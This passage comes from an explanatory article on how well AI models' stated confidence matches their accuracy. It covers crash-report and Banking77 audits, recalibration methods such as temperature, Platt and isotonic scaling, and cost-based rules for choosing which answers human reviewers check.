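Jev's average probability of "yes" was 4.8%, while the true rate, according to the labels, was 2.7%. Most of the answers are "no", so Jev was underconfident, giving "no" too low a probability on average. This would hardly affect someone who ranked the accounts by probability, but someone who added up the probabilities to estimate how many crashes involve a given factor would overcount by about 80%.

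Part of the excess comes from how Jev reports probabilities. It returned them in steps of 0.01 and never returned zero in 2.4 million answers, so every probability was at least 0.01. If a factor appears in fewer than 1% of accounts, the average probability has to be too high, however well the model reads. Rafe and Das show that the calibration error is then at least the difference between 0.01 and the base rate. Measured against the official crash database, which records phone use in 0.43% of cases, the error for phone use is at least 0.0057. The average probability that an account mentions a pregnant person was 1.18%, and four-fifths of that came from accounts to which Jev gave the minimum of 0.01. The minimum would have a negligible effect on a question that splits evenly between yes and no.

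Calibration varied across the 16 questions even though the model, the method and the accounts were the same. The ECE ranged from 0.011 for pregnancy to 0.055 for whether the account cites a witness. On six questions, the slope ranged from 1.39 for vehicle defects to 3.23 for aggressive driving. On the other ten, Jev's probabilities separated "yes" from "no" so completely that no finite slope fits.

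An ECE of 0.011 is easy to achieve for a label with a base rate of 0.2%, because a model that gave every account a probability of 0.2% would have an ECE of about zero. Rafe and Das also dropped the 49 judgments on which the coders disagreed or were unsure, so their results apply to accounts that people find clear and could be worse on ambiguous ones.

TypeSafe presents Jev as calibrated, which Almeida explains in the announcement as "higher confidence means higher accuracy." This describes error ranking, and Jev's answers to the crash questions largely fit it. But the probabilities are still wrong by the usual definition of calibration, under which answers given with 80% confidence should be correct 80% of the time. Rafe and Das note that TypeSafe had published no calibration figures to check the stronger claim against.

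### Who defines the label

The crash study also scored the same probabilities against a second reference, the coded fields where officers tick a box for each factor. For hydroplaning, the calibration slope was 0.97 with the coded field and 2.35 with the human labels. Jev's probabilities therefore looked about as extreme as they should be against the coded field, but much too cautious against the human labels. For wrong-way driving, the slopes were 1.10 and 1.55.

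Officers often describe a factor in their account without ticking the box for it. When Jev marked an account as involving hydroplaning, the coded field matched 72% of the time and the human coders agreed 96% of the time. The database has no exact field for hydroplaning, so Rafe and Das used a related one, which probably adds to the gap. Missing ticks make confident, correct answers look like errors, which lowers the slope. The ECE for hydroplaning was 0.017 with either reference, because it mostly reflects the many accounts with a low probability and a correct "no". A tester who reported only the ECE would have missed the effect of the choice of reference.

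The coded field is the right reference for predicting what the official database will contain, and the human labels are right for finding out what is in the account. But one set of probabilities can't be calibrated to both, just as it can't match both the majority label and the label distribution when reviewers disagree.

The wording of the question is also part of the definition. At first, Jev counted some police pursuits as aggressive driving. Rafe and Das added a sentence that excluded them and reran a fixed sample of 2,000 accounts. In the 13 accounts that mentioned a pursuit, Jev's average probability fell from 0.395 to 0.160, while its answers to the other questions hardly changed. Compared with labels made for those accounts under the old wording, Jev's confidence in "yes" would now be too low.

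### Training

The LifeEval table includes two closely related models from the same company, DeepSeek-V3, a chat model, and DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model. Their guesses were almost equally good, with a true probability of success of 53.3% for V3 and 54.4% for R1, but V3's ECE was four times as high. The difference in ECE therefore comes from the confidence they assigned to their guesses. Across all the models, the correlation between stated confidence and the true probability averaged 0.94 for the five reasoning models and 0.48 for the six chat models.

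Reasoning seems a plausible cause, since a model that works through the life expectancy of an 80-year-old man has something to base a probability on. But Michael and colleagues also asked the chat models to reason step by step, so the reasoning models' advantage probably comes from training and not just from extra text. The reasoning models also tended to be newer and larger. Gemini 2.5 Flash, which the study classes as a chat model, had a hard-easy slope of only 0.192.

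The same kind of training appears to hurt on language judgements that divide people. When Ni and colleagues asked models to predict how reviewers would split on contested items, reasoning models beat comparable chat models in only 18% of comparisons. They too compared R1 with V3, and in the cases they read, R1 tended to assume that everyone would apply the guidelines in the same way. That assumption is harmful when reviewers dispute a comment, although it does no harm on a question about a life table. The two studies used different measures, so they don't prove that reasoning training trades one kind of calibration for the other. Their results still make it unsafe to infer a model's calibration on disputed judgements from its calibration on questions with a definite answer.

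Training a model to state its confidence on one kind of task may also leave it poorly calibrated on others. Kadavath and colleagues trained models on trivia to estimate their own chance of success, but the estimates were poorly calibrated on mathematics and programming. Signals from inside one model may not carry over to other models either. Grünefeld and colleagues trained a classifier to recognise correct answers from the uncertainty estimates of three models, then tested it on a fourth. It did no better than chance, and sometimes the relationship between uncertainty and correctness was reversed.

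The crash labels show how much calibration can differ between strong models on one task. Rafe and Das asked Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-5.6 Sol to write a probability for each question in the same set. The F1 score in the table combines the share of "yes" answers that were right with the share of true cases the model found.

| Model | F1 score | ECE | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jev 1.13 | 0.908 | 0.023 | 1.63 |
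| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.967 | 0.028 | 2.55 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.885 | 0.003 | 0.98 |

The most accurate model had the highest ECE. The least accurate model was the best calibrated, although its F1 score was not clearly different from Jev's. The two models that write text gave their confidence in the same way, so the gap between them comes from the models. Jev's figures are less comparable because its developer trained it to return probabilities directly.

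### Separating the causes

Nearly all of these comparisons hold the model and the method fixed. They differ in how much else changes.

| Comparison | What changes | What it can show |
|---|---|---|
| LifeEval, 1-year and 20-year margins | Difficulty | The effect of difficulty, on one unusual task |
| Crash accounts, coded fields and human labels | The reference answer | The effect of the label's definition |
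| Clear and ambiguous questions within AmbigQA | Ambiguity, and the number of answers that count as right | Mostly the effect of ambiguity, on ranking |
| TriviaQA and MAQA | Ambiguity, topics, and the definition of ignorance | A large drop with several possible causes |
| TriviaQA and TruthfulQA | Misconceptions, difficulty and style | That the best method depends on the questions |
| The 16 crash questions | Base rate, difficulty and wording | That calibration varies within one data set |
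| Logic puzzles and science questions | Task class, difficulty and number of options | Little about task class on its own |

A model's calibration can differ between factual questions and language judgements just because one set has more hard items. Suppose a model gives every answer 75% confidence and, on both tasks, gets 50% of the hard items and 90% of the easy ones right. If 70% of the factual questions are hard, its accuracy on them is 62% and it is overconfident by 13 points. If only 20% of the language judgements are hard, its accuracy on them is 82% and it is underconfident by 7 points. Yet on both tasks, it is overconfident by 25 points on hard items and underconfident by 15 points on easy ones.

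Faulty labels would also distort the measured calibration. If 5% of the right/wrong marks on the language judgements were flipped, the measured accuracy would fall from 82% to about 79%, and almost half of the underconfidence would disappear without any change in the model.

A fair test would therefore compare factual and language items on which the model is about equally accurate and the reference answers are about equally reliable. Michael and colleagues' study comes closest, though it wasn't designed for this comparison. Its science questions test factual knowledge, and its SAT questions test what a reader can infer from a passage. Both sets were easy for the models, and nearly all the models were underconfident on both. This suggests that difficulty mattered more than task class, at least for reading questions whose answers were settled by an exam board.

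## Correcting confidence with reviewed labels, and deciding what a person should check

Calibration differs so much between tasks that a correction that works for one may make confidence less accurate on another. Anyone relying on a model's confidence therefore needs labelled answers from the same task. Recalibration uses these labels to fit a function that converts the model's stated confidence into a corrected one, without changing the model. Molas recommends treating Jev's outputs as scores that rank examples well, and says that a few hundred labels can be enough to turn them into usable probabilities.

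### Three ways to adjust a confidence figure

Temperature scaling divides the log-odds by the fitted temperature, T. If T is 1.5, a yes/no answer given at 0.90 changes as follows:

$$\ln\frac{0.90}{0.10} = 2.20, \qquad \frac{2.20}{1.5} = 1.46, \qquad \frac{1}{1+e^{-1.46}} \approx 0.81$$

An answer with 0.95 confidence falls to 0.88, so it still ranks above the first one. Dividing by a positive number keeps yes/no answers in the same order, so their AUROC doesn't change.

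With three or more options, the top answer to each question also stays the same, as Guo and colleagues point out, but the ranking of questions by confidence can change. Suppose a model gives probabilities of 0.60, 0.20 and 0.20 on one question and 0.58, 0.41 and 0.01 on another. At a temperature of 2, the top probabilities become 0.46 and 0.51, so the second question now ranks higher.

For Platt scaling, the tester fits the same line as for the calibration slope and uses its slope and intercept to calculate the corrected log-odds. Temperature scaling has no intercept, which matters when base rates differ. For the company where 2% of messages are spam instead of 20%, a slope of 1 and an intercept of −2.5 lower 80% to the correct 25%. Temperature scaling could not make this correction because it never moves a yes/no probability across 50%.

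Isotonic regression fits the step function closest to the results, assuming only that accuracy doesn't fall as confidence rises. Suppose a tester has 50 labelled answers at each of four confidence levels, and the accuracies are 58%, 72%, 66% and 84%. The dip from 72% to 66% breaks that assumption, so isotonic regression merges the two middle groups and gives both 69%. *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (2025) notes that isotonic regression can correct any distortion that keeps the order, but overfits more easily than Platt scaling. *Trustworthy Calibration or Vulnerability?* (2026) explains that merging also creates ties, which can lose some of the ranking, whereas Platt scaling keeps it.

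The table applies all three methods to the earlier example of 100 answers.

| Stated confidence | Accuracy | Temperature 1.4 | Platt (slope 0.75, intercept −0.09) | Isotonic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.69 | 0.68 | 0.65 |
| 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.54 | 0.52 | 0.55 |

Isotonic regression looks perfect only because it copies the three accuracies, which come from 20 to 40 answers each. A fair comparison needs new answers.

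### How many labels each method needs

A temperature is a single number that every labelled answer helps to estimate, so a small sample can be enough. Platt scaling needs somewhat more labels. The slope in the 100-answer example has a standard error of 0.24, and halving that would take about 400 labels.

Isotonic regression needs the most reviewed labels, because it estimates the accuracy of each step only from the answers in that step. A step of 50 answers with 69% accuracy has a standard error of 6.5 percentage points, and reducing this to 3 points would take about 240 answers in that step alone. Small groups at the top of the scale are especially risky. If a model's ten most confident answers each have a 90% chance of being right, there is a 35% chance that all ten are right. If they are, isotonic regression will raise their confidence to 100%.

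More flexible correction methods can be much worse than a single temperature. Guo and colleagues tested one that computes each option's corrected score from a weighted sum of all the original scores, with separate weights for each option. For an image classifier with 100 options, this meant fitting 10,100 numbers, and the ECE rose from 0.165 to 0.255. A single temperature reduced it from 0.165 to 0.013. In *Structured Matrix Scaling for Multi-Class Calibration* (2025), simple and richer corrections for yes/no predictions did about equally well with few labels, and the richest one did better with more labels.

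The largest comparison, *CalArena* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2026), covered nearly 2,000 combinations of model and data set. It ranked the methods by how much each improved the Brier score on new data. For yes/no predictions, Platt scaling on log-odds and two closely related methods ranked highest. Applying the same formula to the probabilities themselves, as the software library scikit-learn does, made some models worse. Standard isotonic regression did worse than a variant that joins the steps with sloping lines. Methods based on bins or steps scored well on the ECE but often made the probabilities worse overall.

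In a comparison of correction methods on image classifiers and models for tabular data, no method was consistently better than leaving the probabilities unchanged for one large group of older models. The comparison did not include language models, so its ranking of methods is only a starting point for language models.

### What recalibration cannot repair

Adjusting a confidence figure cannot add information about which answers are right, so a correction can lower the Brier score only by improving calibration. Berta and colleagues use this fact in their scoring, where any drop in the Brier score directly measures the improvement in calibration.

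Poor raw calibration is a weak reason to reject a model if labels are available to correct it. In *Predicting Good Probabilities with Supervised Learning*, Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana (2005) found that boosted trees, random forests and support vector machines gave the best probabilities after correction, of the methods they tested.

One correction also can't fix opposite errors on different tasks, such as Jev's underconfidence about phishing emails and overconfidence about harmful intent.

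### The Banking77 test

Islam, who works at Verne, a firm that builds such systems, tested how much a few labels could improve Jev. The test used 1,232 messages from Banking77, a public set of customer messages to banks, each labelled with one of 77 reasons for writing. Jev's average confidence was 88.1% and its accuracy was 79.5%. The ECE was 0.086, which equals the 8.6-point gap between confidence and accuracy, so hardly any group of answers was underconfident. Underconfident groups would have reduced the overall gap but added to the ECE.

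Islam then fitted a temperature to some of the messages and measured the ECE on the rest, repeating this for 50 random splits. The median ECE fell from 0.092 to 0.059 with 50 labels and to 0.058 with 400, so 50 labels gave almost all the improvement that a temperature could provide. The remaining error is partly the noise floor, but some of it may be miscalibration that a temperature can't correct. Platt scaling or isotonic regression might make better use of the other 350 labels. In the crash-report audit, either method cut Jev's calibration error from 0.023 to 0.007.

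Jev gave 41% of its answers a confidence of 1.0, and 97.5% of those were right. Temperature scaling can't lower a probability of exactly 1 or raise one of exactly 0. A tester can replace the zeros with a tiny number before scaling, but then every option that had a zero gets the same probability.

On 6.2% of the messages, Jev gave the correct option a probability of exactly zero. These messages make up about three in ten of its errors. No threshold on the option probabilities can recover the right answer for them, and neither can using Jev's second choice. A person who reads the message can still find the right answer, but only if Jev's confidence in the wrong one is low enough to trigger a check.

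### Recalibrating to a label distribution

These methods need a target, and when reviewers disagree, the majority label is often the wrong one. Tao, Luo and colleagues keep temperature scaling but fit it to the share of reviewers who chose each label. They choose the T that minimises

$$-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{k}\bar\pi_k(x_i)\,\ln q_k(x_i;T)$$

where π̄ₖ is the share of reviewers who chose label k and qₖ is the model's probability for it after scaling. Take a group of yes/no items on which reviewers split 70/30 and the model gives the majority label 90%. With majority labels as the target, the loss keeps falling as confidence rises towards 100%. With the shares as the target, it is lowest at 70%, which takes a temperature of 2.6.

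The method doesn't require many labels per item. Suppose 70% of reviewers choose the majority label on each of 100 items. If one randomly chosen reviewer labels each item, about 70 labels will match the majority and 30 won't, which gives roughly the same temperature as many labels per item would. A project with money for 500 labels could therefore label 500 items once each instead of 100 items five times. It would have to use each reviewer's own label, and the labels wouldn't show which items are ambiguous.

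Tao, Luo and colleagues tested this on ChaosNLI, fitting each correction on half of the 3,113 sentence pairs and testing it on the other half. The table shows the ECE against randomly drawn reviewers for two language models trained to classify sentence pairs.

| Correction | RoBERTa-Large | DeBERTa-v3 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.278 | 0.360 |
| Temperature, majority labels | 0.106 | 0.116 |
| Temperature, one random label per item | 0.028 | 0.032 |
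| Temperature, full label distribution | 0.032 | 0.035 |
| Isotonic regression, full label distribution | 0.027 | 0.022 |
| Weighted mix of all scores, full label distribution | 0.026 | 0.032 |

The choice of target labels made far more difference than the choice of method. When Tao, Luo and colleagues fitted the weighted mix, the most flexible method, to majority labels, its ECE for RoBERTa-Large was 0.116, slightly worse than that of a temperature fitted to the same labels. Isotonic regression had the lowest ECE for DeBERTa-v3 but a worse Brier score than the temperature fitted to majority labels (0.554 against 0.549). This is consistent with the CalArena finding that step functions can improve the ECE while making the probabilities worse.

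Results were similar on a set of 10,000 small photographs with about 51 human labels each. For one classifier, the ECE was 0.043 with majority labels and 0.015 with either one random label or the full label distribution. About 250 labelled photographs were enough to bring the ECE below 0.02. Two tests on skin images also favoured the label distribution, but they are weaker evidence because a statistical model generated the disagreement among labellers. That model gave every image of a condition the same chance of confusion, however clear the image was.

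If a project has only majority labels, Tao, Luo and colleagues suggest softening them using the model's average uncertainty. For example, if there are three possible labels and the model gives the majority label 80% on average, the method spreads the other 20% evenly over all three, so the target becomes 87% for the majority label and 7% for each of the others. This cut the ECE to 0.042 for RoBERTa-Large and 0.027 for DeBERTa-v3. But the method assumes that the model's average uncertainty is about the same as the rate at which people disagree. That assumption failed on one of the skin-image tests, and the ECE fell only from 0.170 to 0.155.

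### When a check is worth its cost

Calibrated confidence tells a user which answers to check once the user knows what checks and errors cost. Suppose a check costs 1, an error costs 10, and the checker is always right. Accepting an answer with confidence p has an expected cost of 10(1 − p), and checking it costs 1. Checking is cheaper if

$$10(1-p) > 1, \qquad \text{that is, if } p < 0.90$$

In general, the threshold is 1 minus the cost of a check divided by the cost of an error.

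Now suppose a model gives 1,000 answers with a stated confidence of 0.92, but only 80% of them are right. The user expects 80 errors at a cost of 800 and accepts all the answers, since checking them would cost 1,000. In fact there are 200 errors, which cost 2,000, so trusting the stated confidence costs the user 1,000 more than checking would have.

The opposite mistake, understating confidence, costs less. If the model states 0.80 and 92% of the answers are right, the user spends 1,000 on checks when accepting every answer would have cost 800. If the model states 0.99 and 95% are right, the error adds no cost, because both figures are above the threshold.

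A user can also move the threshold instead of correcting the confidence figures. If the right temperature is 1.5, a stated probability of 0.96 corresponds to a true one of 0.90, so a user who wants to check everything with a true probability below 0.90 should check everything stated below 0.96. Husain and Saha tune thresholds for decision models that look for errors in the records of an apartment-leasing agent. They choose the threshold on some of the labelled records and test it on the others. They warn against keeping the default of 0.50, because a model that gives every faulty record 0.40 and every sound one 0.10 separates them perfectly but flags nothing at that threshold.

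Husain and Saha's main measure, the F1 score, gives missed errors and false alarms equal weight, so a user for whom an error is ten times as bad as a check should instead minimise the total loss from errors and checks. If that ratio changes, a tuned threshold has to be tuned again, while calibrated probabilities can be compared with a new threshold.

A target for average accuracy can accept messages that this rule would send to a person. Islam estimates that with a 95% target, 58% to 60% of the Banking77 messages could skip human review. But 41% of all messages had a confidence of 1.0, and their labels were right 97.5% of the time. The labels on the other accepted messages could therefore be right only about 89% of the time and still meet the target. With the costs above, it would be slightly cheaper to have a person check those other messages.

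### When the checker can be wrong

Real checkers miss errors and sometimes change right answers to wrong ones. Let d be the share of wrong answers that the checker corrects and s the share of right answers that the checker spoils. With the same costs, a check is worthwhile if

$$10\,[(1-p)\,d - p\,s] > 1, \qquad \text{that is, if } p < \frac{d - 0.1}{d + s}$$

| Wrong answers corrected (d) | Right answers spoiled (s) | Check if confidence is below |
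|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 0.90 |
| 90% | 2% | 0.87 |
| 70% | 5% | 0.80 |
| 40% | 5% | 0.67 |
| 10% or less | any | never |

A weaker checker should therefore review fewer answers, only those where the model's confidence is lowest. A project team can estimate d and s by mixing answers with known labels into the checker's work.

### Items a reviewer can settle and items that would split reviewers

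For a factual question such as when Motavita was founded, d can be close to 100% because the reviewer can look up the record. On an ambiguous language judgement, a single reviewer's answer may be no better than the model's.

Suppose a model gives a yes/no answer with a confidence of 0.70, and an error means disagreeing with a randomly chosen reader. The confidence could be low because the model is unsure of an answer on which all readers agree, or because readers split 70/30 and the model chose the majority's answer. If one reader reviews an item with that split, a second reader would disagree with the review 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 42% of the time.

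| Reason for the 0.70 | Expected cost of accepting | Expected cost if one reviewer decides |
|---|---|---|
| Model ignorance, all readers agree | 3.0 | 1.0 |
| Item ambiguity, readers split 70/30 | 3.0 | 5.2 |

A threshold of 0.90 sends both items to a reviewer, although checking reduces the loss by 2.0 on one and increases it by 2.2 on the other. If the right answer is instead defined as the majority answer of a large panel, letting one reviewer decide the split item leads to a loss of about 4, while accepting the model's answer leads to almost none.

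For ambiguous items, a project can ask the customer for the missing detail, clarify the labelling rule, or allow more than one answer instead of relying on a single check. *Cheating at search with jev* (Turnbull, 2026) gives an example from a furniture shop's search engine, where most products relevant to "red sofa" are in one category but those relevant to "office sofa" are spread over many. Turnbull leaves searches like "office sofa" without a category and counts any category Jev predicts for them as a failure, because limiting the results to that category would hide products the shopper wants. Requiring a reviewer to pick one category would cause the same problem.

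A project can decide how much to spend on such measures by having two people independently label a sample of low-confidence items. Their rate of disagreement helps estimate how much of the doubt comes from ambiguity.

### High risk and high value of review

Often a team can check only a fixed number of answers, whatever the threshold recommends. The obvious policy is to check the riskiest ones first, and a risk-coverage curve shows the error rate among the answers left unchecked. Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Is Not Review Value*, argue that this can waste reviewers' time on errors they can't fix. They rank answers by

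$$\text{review value} = \frac{\text{risk of error} \times \text{fixability} \times \text{impact}}{\text{cost of review}}$$

Fixability is how clearly the available evidence points to one correction. It plays a similar role to d in the formula for imperfect checkers. Suppose each error carries a loss of 10. Reviewing an answer with a 60% risk of error reduces the expected loss by 0.6 if the reviewer could fix an error one time in ten. Reviewing an answer with a 30% risk reduces it by nearly 3 if the reviewer could almost always fix an error.

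Park and colleagues built 720 answers to questions about financial tables and scientific claims, half of them correct and half containing an error of a known type. When only 144 answers could be reviewed, ranking by risk left 60.5% of the wrong answers unreviewed, and ranking by review value left 60.0%. The lowest possible figure with 144 reviews was 60%, so both methods filled the queue almost entirely with wrong answers. But the queue ranked by risk included about 43 errors that the evidence could correct, compared with about 102 in the queue ranked by review value.

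The table shows the assumed fixability and impact of each type of error, and what happened to it under the review-value ranking.

| Type of error | Fixability | Impact | Left unreviewed | Correctable from the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong number | 1.00 | 1 | 7% | 60 of 60 |
| Reversed direction | 0.81 | 1 | 50% | 60 of 60 |
| Unsupported addition | 0.42 | 2 | 78% | 32 of 60 |
| Wrong conclusion | 0.20 | 3 | 63% | 0 of 120 |
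| Overstated scope | 0.09 | 2 | 100% | 0 of 60 |

The review-value ranking's gain comes from reviewing errors that are easy to fix, such as wrong numbers, and ignoring every claim with an overstated scope. When Park and colleagues weighted errors by impact, this ranking left 67% of the total unreviewed and the risk ranking left 55%. The better ranking therefore depends on what a reviewer can do with a bad answer. If the reviewer can withhold it, finding a serious error is useful even when nobody can correct it, and the risk ranking did better in this test. If the reviewer can only replace it with a corrected one, it matters more whether the error can be fixed.

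The argument that risk and review value differ is sound, but the test gives little evidence of how large the gain would be in practice. Park and colleagues wrote the errors themselves, chose the fixability and impact figures by hand, and used a fixed rule, not a person, to decide which errors reviewers could correct. Raising both components of fixability by 0.2 was enough to remove the advantage. A project could replace these assumptions with its own records of how often reviewers corrected each type of error and how long it took.
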